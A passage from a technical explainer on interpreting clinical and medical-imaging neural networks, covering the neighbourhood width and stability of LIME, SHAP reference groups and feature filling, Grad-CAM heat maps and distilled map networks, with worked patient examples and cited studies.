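The narrow neighbourhood gives the more useful answer for this patient. If lactate alone were normal, the network's risk would fall by 0.50, from 0.70 to 0.20. A narrow neighbourhood also gives different coefficients for patients who get the same one in a wide neighbourhood. For a patient with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, whether under or over 75, the lactate coefficient is 0.10 + 0.40(1 − p), or 0.14 at p = 0.9. In a very wide neighbourhood it is 0.30 for both kinds of patient, the same as in the global surrogate.

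However, narrow coefficients are not shares of the risk. In the last row, the three coefficients add up to 1.05, which is more than the risk of 0.70 because the intercept is −0.35.

Changing the width of the neighbourhood can even reverse the direction of an effect. If lactate added 0.25 on its own and the interaction were −0.40, lactate's coefficient would be +0.05 in a very wide neighbourhood and −0.11 at p = 0.9. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) saw such a reversal in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* when they explained a model of wine quality at a range of widths.

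The software's default weighting is less local than you would expect from the method's name. It sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, and its weighting formula has an extra 2 in the denominator of the exponent. As a result, a copy that differs from the patient on every input still gets a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for an exact copy, however many inputs the table has. Close copies are also rare, since with ten measurements each split into quarters, only about one copy in a million matches the patient's range on all ten.

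### Why repeated runs disagree

Narrowing the neighbourhood causes problems when there are many inputs. Twenty yes/no findings allow over a million different copies. If each finding is on in half of the copies, a run of 5,000 will include only about one that differs from the patient on two findings or fewer. A narrow width puts most of the weight on a few such copies, which will differ from one run to the next.

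*GLIME* (2023) gives a number of copies that guarantees coefficients close to their final values. The formula contains the factors e^(4/σ²) and 2^(4d), where d is the number of features. Going from a very wide neighbourhood to p = 0.9 multiplies the first factor by 6,561, and each extra feature multiplies the second by 16. The guarantee covers the worst case, so many fewer copies may be enough in practice, but it shows how quickly the number needed can grow.

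Ribeiro and colleagues had thought LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original case get little weight. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on synthetic data with eight inputs. A decision tree split the cases into six groups, and within each group three inputs determined the outcome. The models being explained were random forests and boosted trees, not deep networks. The team ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group and recorded the top three inputs each time.

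Different runs selected different inputs. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the inputs that split the cases into groups and missed the three that mattered inside the group. For one of these cases, the team drew the copies from a range ten times narrower. LIME then selected the right three inputs for the random forest. For the boosted trees, it recovered much of the signal from those three but still included one of the group-splitting inputs.

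One remedy is to keep drawing copies until the explanation stops changing. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to determine how many copies are needed. The test is based on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave as samples grow.

Another approach is to repeat LIME and report how well the runs agree. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two scores from 0 to 100. The first averages the share of selected variables that two runs have in common across all pairs of runs, so two runs that share five of their seven variables score 71. The second puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how often the intervals from two runs overlap. On a boosted-tree model of Italian loan applicants, ten runs agreed well with one choice of width and penalty but gave completely different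 explanations with another.

If the intervals are the right size, two of them for the same coefficient will overlap more than 99% of the time, even when both are very wide, so a high second score doesn't mean that a clinician would see similar numbers on each run. Visani and colleagues also warn that runs can agree with one another without matching the original model, as when a very wide neighbourhood gives 0.30 for lactate every time.

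The choice of width thus trades fidelity against stability. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) lets the user set a target R², then searches for the widest neighbourhood that reaches it. Visani and colleagues tested it on a boosted-tree model, not a deep network, that predicted deaths over 20 years among 14,407 people in a US health survey. With a target of 0.9, an extra year of age raised the predicted hazard by 3.56 points for a man of 65 and by 0.79 for a woman of 49. The search took about two minutes per person.

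A steeper effect of age in an older person makes medical sense. But the two coefficients are not strictly comparable, because the search also produced a narrower neighbourhood for the woman, and width alone can change a coefficient. The explanation for her was also less stable.

The same team recommends dropping the ridge penalty, which can distort narrow fits. Garreau and von Luxburg found that the penalty makes almost no difference at the default width with 5,000 copies. It matters when the weights are tiny. With 20 yes/no findings and the width that gave p = 0.9 in the example, 5,000 random copies have a combined weight of about 0.04 on average. The default penalty of 1 would far outweigh them and pull the coefficients towards zero.

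### Copies of patients who could not exist

LIME draws each input separately, so the copies lose any relationship between inputs. Haemoglobin and haematocrit, two measures of red blood cells, normally rise and fall together. If real patients always fell in the same quarter for both, 75% of LIME's copies would still have the two values in different quarters, and 12.5% would combine the lowest quarter of one with the highest quarter of the other.

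The network has never been trained on such patients, and its training does not constrain the scores it gives them. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that it may therefore behave differently on these copies than on real data. In Craven's test on telephone faults, cases drawn in much the same way made a global surrogate less faithful.

*DLIME* (2019), a version of LIME for computer-aided diagnosis, uses real patients instead of random samples, so every run gives the same explanation. It sorts the training data into clusters of similar cases, finds the cluster that contains most of the patient's nearest neighbours, and fits a linear regression to everyone in that cluster.

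The drawback, as Visani and colleagues note in *OptiLIME*, is that the fit can be poor where there are few training cases. This affects unusual patients most, and they are often the ones whose scores need explaining. Real data also make it harder to separate the effects of correlated inputs. If haemoglobin and haematocrit always change in proportion within the cluster, regression cannot show which of them the network uses.

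### What the ranges hide

A linear model is a reasonable first test of any explanation method because it is already simple. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that when the number of copies is large, LIME's default version gives inputs that a linear model ignores a coefficient of zero, and every other coefficient is proportional to the true one. Width does not affect these coefficients, just as the coefficient for age stays at 0.05 in the example.

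However, the proportion differs between inputs and depends on where the ranges fall. For a true coefficient λ, LIME returns

$$\beta = \lambda\,(m_{\text{own}} - m_{\text{others}})$$

where m_own is the average value in the patient's range and m_others is the mean of the averages in the other ranges. Suppose a model adds one percentage point of risk for each year of age, and the training patients are spread evenly from 40 to 80. A patient of 62 falls in the range 60 to 70, with an average of 65. The other three ranges average 58.3, so the coefficient for age is +6.7 points. A patient of 59 falls in the range below and gets −6.7, although the model treats the two almost identically.

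With five ranges instead of four, the 62-year-old patient falls in the middle one, from 56 to 64. The average for that range is 60, the same as the average for the other four together, so the coefficient is zero even though age is driving the risk. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in an experiment with ten inputs, where switching from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

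Ranges also hide thresholds that fall inside them. Suppose a network's predicted risk jumps when lactate passes 4, and the top quarter of training patients starts at 2.5. Patients with lactates of 2.6 and 8 then get the same lactate coefficient, provided their other values fall in matching ranges, because LIME's explanation depends only on the ranges. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that an input can get a large coefficient even when the model is flat around the patient, if the output rises at distant points that share the patient's range for that input.

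They suggest using more ranges, or none, when the exact value matters, and the software allows both. Even then, the coefficients are not easy to interpret. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyzed a simplified version of LIME and found that the coefficients were roughly proportional to the model's slopes at the patient's values, but that even a small change in width could change their size. It advises against relying too heavily on the size.

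### Findings that act together

Even with these repairs, a linear formula cannot show an interaction. At p = 0.9, LIME gives weights of 0.46 for lactate, 0.46 for low blood pressure and 0.05 for age. If treatment corrected the blood pressure, raised lactate would add only 0.10 to the network's risk estimate, not the 0.46 a reader would expect from LIME. For a patient over 75 with neither of the other findings, this surrogate gives a risk of −0.22, while the network gives 0.10.

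Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the patient. They proposed measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The software returns an R² with each explanation, so a hospital could display it beside the bars. In the example, though, R² is 0.97 at p = 0.9, so a user would have little reason to suspect that the explanation is missing an interaction.

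Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, measured the problem on a deep image classifier. LIME gave the two most important regions of a dog photograph scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first region visible, the classifier gave the correct breed a probability of 77%. Adding the second raised it to just 81%, because the two regions carried much of the same information.

Their alternative fits a regression tree to the altered copies. A tree can put patients with both findings in a separate leaf, and one tree can cover several diagnoses, whereas LIME needs a separate formula for each. Under certain conditions, the tree matches the network exactly on the on/off features. For the example patient, eight leaves are enough, one for each copy. With 20 findings, covering every combination would need over a million leaves, so a readable tree must omit some.

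Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, try to get a closer fit from a tree. They fit an ordinary tree to the weighted copies, then rewrite it as a small neural network and replace each sharp yes/no split with a smooth curve. They then adjust all the splits and leaf values together to match the original model. They tested the method on eight data sets, with a deep network with four hidden layers as the original model. Fidelity is the R² on altered copies. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients or importances from repeated runs, where 1 means they always have the same relative sizes.

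| Data set | Fidelity: linear | Fidelity: tree | Fidelity: neural tree | Stability: linear | Stability: tree | Stability: neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
| House prices in Ames | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

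The neural tree was more faithful than the ordinary tree on all eight data sets, and more faithful than the linear surrogate on all but the Ames house prices. The breast cancer row also shows that a stable explanation can have low fidelity. The linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation on every run but missed nearly half of the variation in the network's outputs.

On the digits, the neural tree's stability fell to 0.816. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can be useful, since it raises the chance of finding an especially faithful explanation. That might help a researcher who compares many runs, but a clinician who sees only one cannot tell whether its explanation is especially faithful.

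They also argue that people can still read the neural tree by following a path from the top to a leaf. This is less convincing, because smooth splits can send a patient partly down both branches. An ordinary split turns any value above its threshold into 1, but with the smoothing used in these tests, a value 0.1 above the threshold becomes about 0.1 before the final adjustment. Several leaves can then contribute to the prediction, so the path a clinician follows may account for only part of it.

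## Dividing a score among the inputs: SHAP

LIME's coefficients do not add up to the score they explain, as the example of the patient with all three findings showed. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the patient's score and a reference score. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

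### The Shapley value

In SHAP the inputs are the players and the score is the winnings. Call the full set of d inputs N. For any subset S, v(S) is the model's output when it receives the patient's own values for the inputs in S and reference values for the rest. The attribution for input i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

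The term in brackets is the change in output when input i is added to the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. An input's attribution is therefore the average change in output it causes when the inputs switch one at a time from reference values to the patient's values, taken over every possible order.

SHAP can compare the example patient with one who has none of the three findings, which can be added in six orders. In three of them, raised lactate is added before low blood pressure and increases the risk by 0.10. In the other three it is added afterwards and increases the risk by 0.50. Its attribution is the average, 0.30, and low blood pressure likewise gets 0.30. Age adds 0.05 in every order. The total is 0.65, which takes the risk from 0.05 to 0.70. Raised lactate and low blood pressure each get half of the 0.40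 interaction, but a reader cannot tell from the 0.30 alone that most of it depends on the other finding.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, an input that never changes v gets zero, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. That proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal. But Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that the proof takes v as given. The analyst still has to choose the reference values and how to fill them in, and both choices change the shares.

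### KernelSHAP as a weighted surrogate

Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so working through the formula soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP uses a different route to the same numbers. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on subsets of the inputs:

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

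The fit must also match the model exactly on the empty set and the full set, where the formula gives infinite weight. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are the Shapley values when the fit uses these weights and includes all subsets. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe LIME and KernelSHAP as the same kind of local fit with different neighbourhoods.

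LIME and KernelSHAP weight altered copies of the patient's data very differently. LIME always gives less weight to copies farther from the patient. KernelSHAP gives equal weight to a copy that keeps only one of the patient's values and a copy that loses only one. With 20 inputs, either of these copies gets about 49,000 times the weight of a copy that keeps ten.

With three inputs, all six subsets between empty and full have a weight of 1/3, so the example is easy to check.

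| Findings the copy keeps | Weight | Network | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| age | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| lactate | 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| blood pressure | 1/3 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| lactate, age | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| blood pressure, age | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| lactate, blood pressure | 1/3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| all three | infinite | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The surrogate again has coefficients of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05. It matches the model's score exactly on four rows and is 0.20 too high on the other four, where the patient keeps only one of the two interacting findings.

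KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of subsets, so its attributions are estimates. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran the method 250 times on one prediction from census data and found that nearly all the error came from variation between runs. The original method includes no measure of uncertainty and no guidance on how many subsets to draw. Covert and Lee added both, and reduced the variation by pairing each subset with the inputs it leaves out, such as lactate alone with blood pressure and age together.

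Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved why the pairs help. The part of v that takes the same value on a subset and its complement has no effect on Shapley values, and pairing separates it from the part that does. Their estimator fits only the part that affects Shapley values. On US health survey data with 79 inputs, its mean squared error was about a tenth that of LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, for the same number of sampled subsets.

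Fumagalli and colleagues also point out that the most effective estimators fit a surrogate and return its exact Shapley values. If the surrogate is the wrong type, the estimates can stay wrong however many subsets the analyst samples. Boosted trees have this problem when they stand in for a network, unless the estimator corrects for what they miss.

### Exact for trees, approximate for deep networks

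TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, without sampling, by following the branches of a random forest or a set of boosted trees. Its running time is proportional to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the depth squared. For 100 trees with eight leaves and three levels, that product is 7,200, whereas the 109 inputs in the Los Angeles intensive care study have about 6 × 10³² subsets. The values are exact only for the trees. If an analyst fits boosted trees to a deep network and runs TreeSHAP on them, the result explains the network only to the extent that the trees reproduce the network's predictions.

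No comparable shortcut exists for deep networks in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, note that exact computation belongs to a class of counting problems that computer scientists consider even harder than NP-hard ones. Software for networks therefore relies on approximations:

- DeepSHAP passes attributions backwards through the layers, treating each nonlinear step as a straight line between its value for the reference and its value for the patient.
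- GradientSHAP averages the network's slopes at random points between the patient and randomly chosen reference cases.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee extended DeepSHAP to chains of different models in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022). They acknowledge that their method is faster but introduces bias, and suggest that for high-stakes decisions it may be better to run an exact method to completion or use an interpretable model.

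Researchers usually test estimators on tiny networks or on models with known exact values, so it is hard to know how large the errors are on a real clinical network. Boetius and colleagues have started to address this with an algorithm that gives guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the exact values. It groups the subsets, works out the smallest and largest change an input could cause within each group, and keeps splitting groups until the bounds are as tight as the user wants. In the worst case, it has to split down to single subsets and evaluate every one, as the exact calculation does.

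### Choosing the reference group

The attributions of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.05 explain why the example patient's risk is higher than that of someone with no findings. A clinician might instead want to know why it is higher than average. The average risk over all eight profiles is 0.275, and the attributions relative to it are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.025.

These numbers are averages of simpler comparisons. Lactate gets 0.30 when the reference patient has neither raised lactate nor low blood pressure, 0.50 when the reference patient has only low blood pressure, and zero when the reference patient already has raised lactate. Half of the reference profiles have raised lactate and the other two cases make up a quarter each, so the average is 0.20.

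| Reference | Reference risk | Lactate | Blood pressure | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Average of all eight profiles | 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.425 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Over 75 only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every row correctly explains the same output of the same network. The zero for blood pressure in the third row only means that the patient and the reference have the same blood pressure. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that the network ignores blood pressure.

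Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a real deep network, which predicted death within 15 years from US health survey data with an AUROC of 0.872. They explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex were prominent when he was compared with everyone in the survey. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer counted, age counted for less and physical activity counted for much more. They recommend forming reference groups by characteristics that patients cannot change, such as age and sex, so that the attributions go mainly to other inputs.

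*Explainable machine learning framework to predict personalized physiological aging* presents a model that estimates a person's physiological age from laboratory results. Each person's SHAP values can be calculated relative to others of the same chronological age instead of the whole population, which is clearly better for finding people who are ageing unusually fast.

A hospital alert also needs a suitable reference group. If nurses want to know why one patient scored higher than the others on the ward, the reference should be those other patients. If they want to know how the patient differs from stable patients, it should be a group of stable patients. The display should name the group next to the bars. The hospital should also keep the group fixed, or at least record when it changes. If the software redraws the group from recent admissions, a patient's attributions can change even if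 the patient's data and the network stay the same.

### What "removing" an input means

A network normally needs a value for every input, so software must fill in a replacement for any input it leaves out. There are two main ways to do this. Independent filling (often called interventional) takes the missing values from reference patients, regardless of the values that remain. Conditional filling (often called observational) uses only values that fit with those that remain. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling but approximated it by treating the inputs as independent.

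Filling in inputs independently creates impossible patients, as LIME does with its altered copies. For a patient with severe anaemia, it can keep the haemoglobin of 70 g/L but replace the haematocrit of about 21% with 45% from a healthy reference patient. SHAP still uses the network's output for that combination when calculating the attributions.

Conditional filling avoids creating impossible patients, but it can give credit to an input the network does not use. Suppose a network estimates a risk of 0.30 when haemoglobin is low and 0.10 when it is not, and ignores haematocrit. Half of all patients have low haemoglobin, and the same patients have low haematocrit. The average risk is 0.20, which leaves 0.10 to divide among the inputs for a patient with low haemoglobin.

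With independent filling, haemoglobin gets the whole 0.10 and haematocrit gets nothing. With conditional filling, each gets 0.05, because either value alone is enough to determine that the risk is 0.30. A second network that used haematocrit instead would give every real patient the same risk as the first. Independent filling would move the whole 0.10 to haematocrit, while conditional filling would still give 0.05 to each.

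Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but when they included it in the explanation, conditional filling gave it some of the credit because it correlates with the inputs the model did use. This can help reveal whether a model relies indirectly on something its developers meant to exclude.

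They argue that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. They trained a second linear model to predict loan defaults, and changing the inputs that independent filling ranked highest reduced the predicted risk much more than changing those that conditional filling ranked highest. In an experiment with real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, conditional filling recovered more of the genes that determined the response. By that reasoning, a hospital checking what a network does should use independent filling, while researchers looking for biology in the data may prefer conditional filling.

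Borrowed values can still combine with the patient's own to describe an impossible patient. A reference group that resembles the patient may reduce this problem, since its values will usually fit better. Conditional filling is also hard in practice because someone has to estimate how each combination of inputs predicts the rest, and researchers disagree about how to do that.

### Networks trained to produce the attributions

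KernelSHAP computes each patient's explanation from scratch, which is slow for a large network. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) does most of the computation in advance by training two extra models.

The first model predicts the original model's output from partial inputs. Training replaces a random set of each case's values with a special marker, and the first model learns to reproduce the original's output for the complete case. Many complete cases share the same visible values, so the best possible prediction is the original's average output over all of them. Predicting this average amounts to conditional filling, which the model learns from data. Jethani and colleagues call this model a surrogate, although nobody reads it as an explanation.

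The other model, the explainer, takes a complete case and returns all its attributions in one pass. Its training minimises KernelSHAP's weighted error over many cases and subsets at once, so it does not need a training set of Shapley values, which would take a great deal of computation to produce.

The explainer's raw attributions may not add up to the right total, so FastSHAP divides the shortfall equally among the inputs. Suppose it returned 0.28, 0.26 and 0.05 for the example patient compared with the patient who has no findings. These total 0.59, which is 0.06 too low, so the correction adds 0.02 to each, giving 0.30, 0.28 and 0.07. Jethani and colleagues proved that this step brings the attributions closer to the true ones overall, and here the total squared error falls from 0.0020 to 0.0008. However, the correction can make individual attributions worse. In this example, the figure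 for age was right before the correction and is wrong after it, even though the total is now correct.

On data about news articles, incomes and bankruptcies, KernelSHAP needed about 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per case to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy against KernelSHAP run until its estimates converged, using the same model for partial inputs. This measures the explainer's error but not the error of the model for partial inputs, and a hospital would need to check both. The explainer is also likely to be least accurate on patients unlike those in its training data.

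*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends this idea by training an explainer for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function as input, such as a measurement that varies across a surface.

### Why the right total is not evidence of fidelity

KernelSHAP's surrogate gives the example patient a risk of exactly 0.70, while LIME with its default width gave 0.63. KernelSHAP forces its surrogate to match the model's output for the patient being explained, so the exact match isn't evidence of better fidelity. Assigning all 0.65 to age would give the same total but would be a very poor explanation.

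A better test of the surrogate is to change one of the patient's findings. If treatment brought the patient's blood pressure back to normal, the network's predicted risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.20. The KernelSHAP surrogate, which matches the network exactly for the original patient, subtracts blood pressure's attribution of 0.30 and predicts 0.40, which is 0.20 too high.

The sign of an attribution can also be the opposite of the effect of raising the input. Both high and low potassium are dangerous, so a good network will predict a higher risk for a patient whose potassium is 2.8 mmol/L than for one at a normal 4.2. With the normal patient as the reference, the low potassium gets a positive attribution, but raising it would lower the risk. If the reference patient instead had high potassium with the same predicted risk, the attribution would be zero, even though a small change in either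 direction would alter the network's output.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, attributions of this kind can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in one input. They cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. For a question about a specific change, they recommend running the model repeatedly with that input changed. In the example, this takes one extra run with normal blood pressure, and the answer is 0.20.

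### Why an attribution is not a treatment target

Even the correct answer of 0.20 describes only the network. Raised lactate is often a sign of poor circulation, and patients who have it tend to deteriorate, so the network has learned to assign them a higher risk. If a drug lowered the lactate reading without improving circulation, the predicted risk would fall by 0.50, but the patient would be no safer.

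The pneumonia model that associated asthma with a lower risk of death shows how this could do harm. *ISeeU* (2019), which used Shapley values to explain a deep network that predicts death in intensive care, explains that patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment and so did better on average. A faithful attribution for such a model would be negative for asthma, and a doctor who read it as a causal effect might withhold the treatment that produced the pattern.

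*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to estimate biological age from six blood markers and sex. One marker is the liver enzyme ALT, which tends to fall in frail older people, although high levels can indicate liver damage. A network that has learned this may add years to a person's estimated age because their ALT is low. Damaging the liver would raise their ALT and could lower the estimated age.

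Causal versions of Shapley values exist, but they require a diagram of which inputs affect each other and the outcome. Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that this diagram is generally unknown or takes a great deal of expertise to draw.

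## Surrogates for medical images and language models

LIME and KernelSHAP both need inputs that can meaningfully be switched on and off, such as raised lactate, and a single pixel doesn't meet this requirement. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, has 50,176 pixels, so a linear surrogate with one coefficient per pixel would need at least that many altered copies of the image. Most of the coefficients would be noise, because changing one pixel hardly moves the network's score. A global surrogate built on pixels would also be of little use, because the same pixel position may fall on a blood vessel in one patient's eye and on the optic disc in another's.

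### From pixels to patches

Image versions of LIME use superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in COVID CT-Scan Classifiers* describes the procedure for lung scans, which also works for photographs of the retina. Suppose a network gives a score of 0.90 for diabetic eye disease to a photograph of a retina with a cluster of small haemorrhages.

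1. A program cuts the photograph into seven patches. The haemorrhages all fall in one of them.
2. The program draws random rows of seven ones and zeros. The row 1011111 keeps every patch except the second.
3. For each row, it copies the photograph and paints a fill colour over every patch marked 0.
4. As with a clinical table, the network scores the copies and LIME fits a weighted linear formula to the scores.
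5. The program tints each patch according to its coefficient and lays the result over the photograph.

The number of copies varies widely. *Explanation-Driven Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Brain Tumour Status* used 150, and *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Explainability in Brain Tumor Datasets Using Post-Heuristic Approaches* used 1,000. If a scan has 50 patches, 150 copies give only three per coefficient, so a second run could easily highlight different patches.

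### What patch size and fill colour do

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases*, which applied LIME to tissue images, warns that the algorithm used to divide an image into patches can greatly influence the explanation. One common algorithm, SLIC, lets the user request an approximate number of patches, while another, Quickshift, has no setting that controls the number directly.

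A large patch may contain both the haemorrhages and a printed date, and one coefficient then covers both. Smaller patches may split the haemorrhages in two. The halves then interact, which a linear formula cannot represent, so LIME can give them the same coefficients whether the prediction requires both halves or either one is enough.

The fill colour matters because a program can't delete part of an image and has to put something in its place. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* describes greying out patches of skin images, and other studies use black. On a chest X-ray, air looks black, so a black patch may resemble a finding. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a network that correctly labelled a brain MRI scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when they blacked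 out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible.

In the retinal example, suppose hiding the haemorrhages lowers the score by 0.60, and every black patch, wherever it is, lowers it by a further 0.04. LIME then gives the haemorrhage patch 0.64 and each of the other six patches 0.04, so the six patches of healthy retina appear to contribute 0.24, over a quarter of the score. The surrogate's R² is 1 because the network does respond to black patches this way. However, this R² measures fidelity to the network's behaviour on photographs with blacked-out patches, which no camera would produce.

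Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output scores, so that the corrected answer for a partly blacked-out image matches the network's answer for the complete image. With two possible diagnoses, the correction has only six parameters, so it takes little computation to fit. On the brain scans, it improved the rankings that LIME and SHAP gave to the patches. However, the training target stays "tumor" even when the black patches cover the tumour, so the correction may also shrink the drop in score that hiding a tumour ought to cause.

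### Heat maps read from inside the network

Most of the coloured overlays in radiology papers come from Grad-CAM, which fits no surrogate. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, each grid is 7 by 7, so one cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Grad-CAM computes

$$M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)$$

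where A_k is the k-th grid and α_k is the average gradient for that grid, meaning how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would rise if the grid's values rose slightly. The software then stretches M over the image.

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, with no altered copies and no fill colour, but it requires access to the network's internals. A heat map also makes no prediction for a changed image, so one cannot calculate an R² for it as one can for a surrogate.

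Heat maps have nevertheless exposed serious faults. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, lists chest X-ray networks that relied on portable scanners, the habits of particular hospitals, or the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. It cites a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from two institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising where an image came from.

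Zech and colleagues trained one network to detect pneumonia and another to identify the institution each image came from. The second network was right for more than 99.9% of images. Its heat maps were brightest in the corners, and on some images they highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The pneumonia network's AUROC fell from 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions to 0.82 at a third. The heat maps show only what the institution network used, but the pneumonia network's lower AUROC at the third institution is evidence that it had learned something similar.

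Covering the token would not have removed every clue. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites 5,478 prostate MRI studies from 13 European centres. Differences in scanner manufacturer and coil lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average when researchers tested a network on equipment it had not seen in training. A patch surrogate would not easily show this, because a scanner affects contrast or noise throughout the image.

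A sensible-looking heat map is weak evidence that a network is sound. The radiology review describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues gradually replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, and several widely used heat-map methods kept producing similar maps. It also reports that in mammography the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion experts had marked only 41% of the time, though this figure measures the map's agreement with experts (plausibility) rather than how accurately it reflects the network's computation (fidelity).

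### Student networks that draw the map

Distillation can also produce a map. Lee and Kim (2021), in *Explaining Neural Networks Using Attentive Knowledge Distillation*, trained a student network to match both the true labels and the output scores of a ResNet-50 teacher. Extra modules in the student amplify the regions most useful for the answer, and a further network turns the signals from these modules into a map. Training favours maps that preserve the score when everything outside the highlighted area is darkened. It also penalises the map's total brightness, because otherwise an all-white map would be perfect.

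Lee and Kim call this a surrogate, but the student has about as many weights as the teacher, and people read only the map. Lee and Kim tested the maps with two scores. For the deletion score, they erased pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the network's score dropped. A faster drop gives a lower deletion score, which is better. For the insertion score, they restored pixels in the same order, and higher is better. The methods they compared included RISE, which averages the network's responses to thousands of random masks.

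| Method | Everyday photographs: insertion | Everyday photographs: deletion | Bird species: insertion | Bird species: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student network | 0.705 | 0.121 | 0.714 | 0.076 |
| RISE | 0.734 | 0.108 | 0.746 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.694 | 0.122 | 0.653 | 0.129 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.125 | 0.698 | 0.081 |

RISE scored best, but the student was about 800 times faster, producing 24 maps per second. LIME did worst on birds, where the deciding detail may be a beak or wing bar smaller than a patch.

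None of the images were medical, and the method will probably work less well for some diseases. The student's maps came out spotted or dim, and sometimes highlighted the wrong place, when the evidence was large and spread out, as fluid throughout both lungs would be. The student was also 2.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher on everyday photographs and 2.3 points more accurate on birds, so the two must have disagreed on at least that share of images in each set. Lee and Kim did not report the actual rate of agreement. Both scores also involve erasing parts of the image, so the fill-colour problem applies to them too. If a network classifies any partly erased scan as healthy, almost any map will get a good deletion score.

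### Surrogates for named findings

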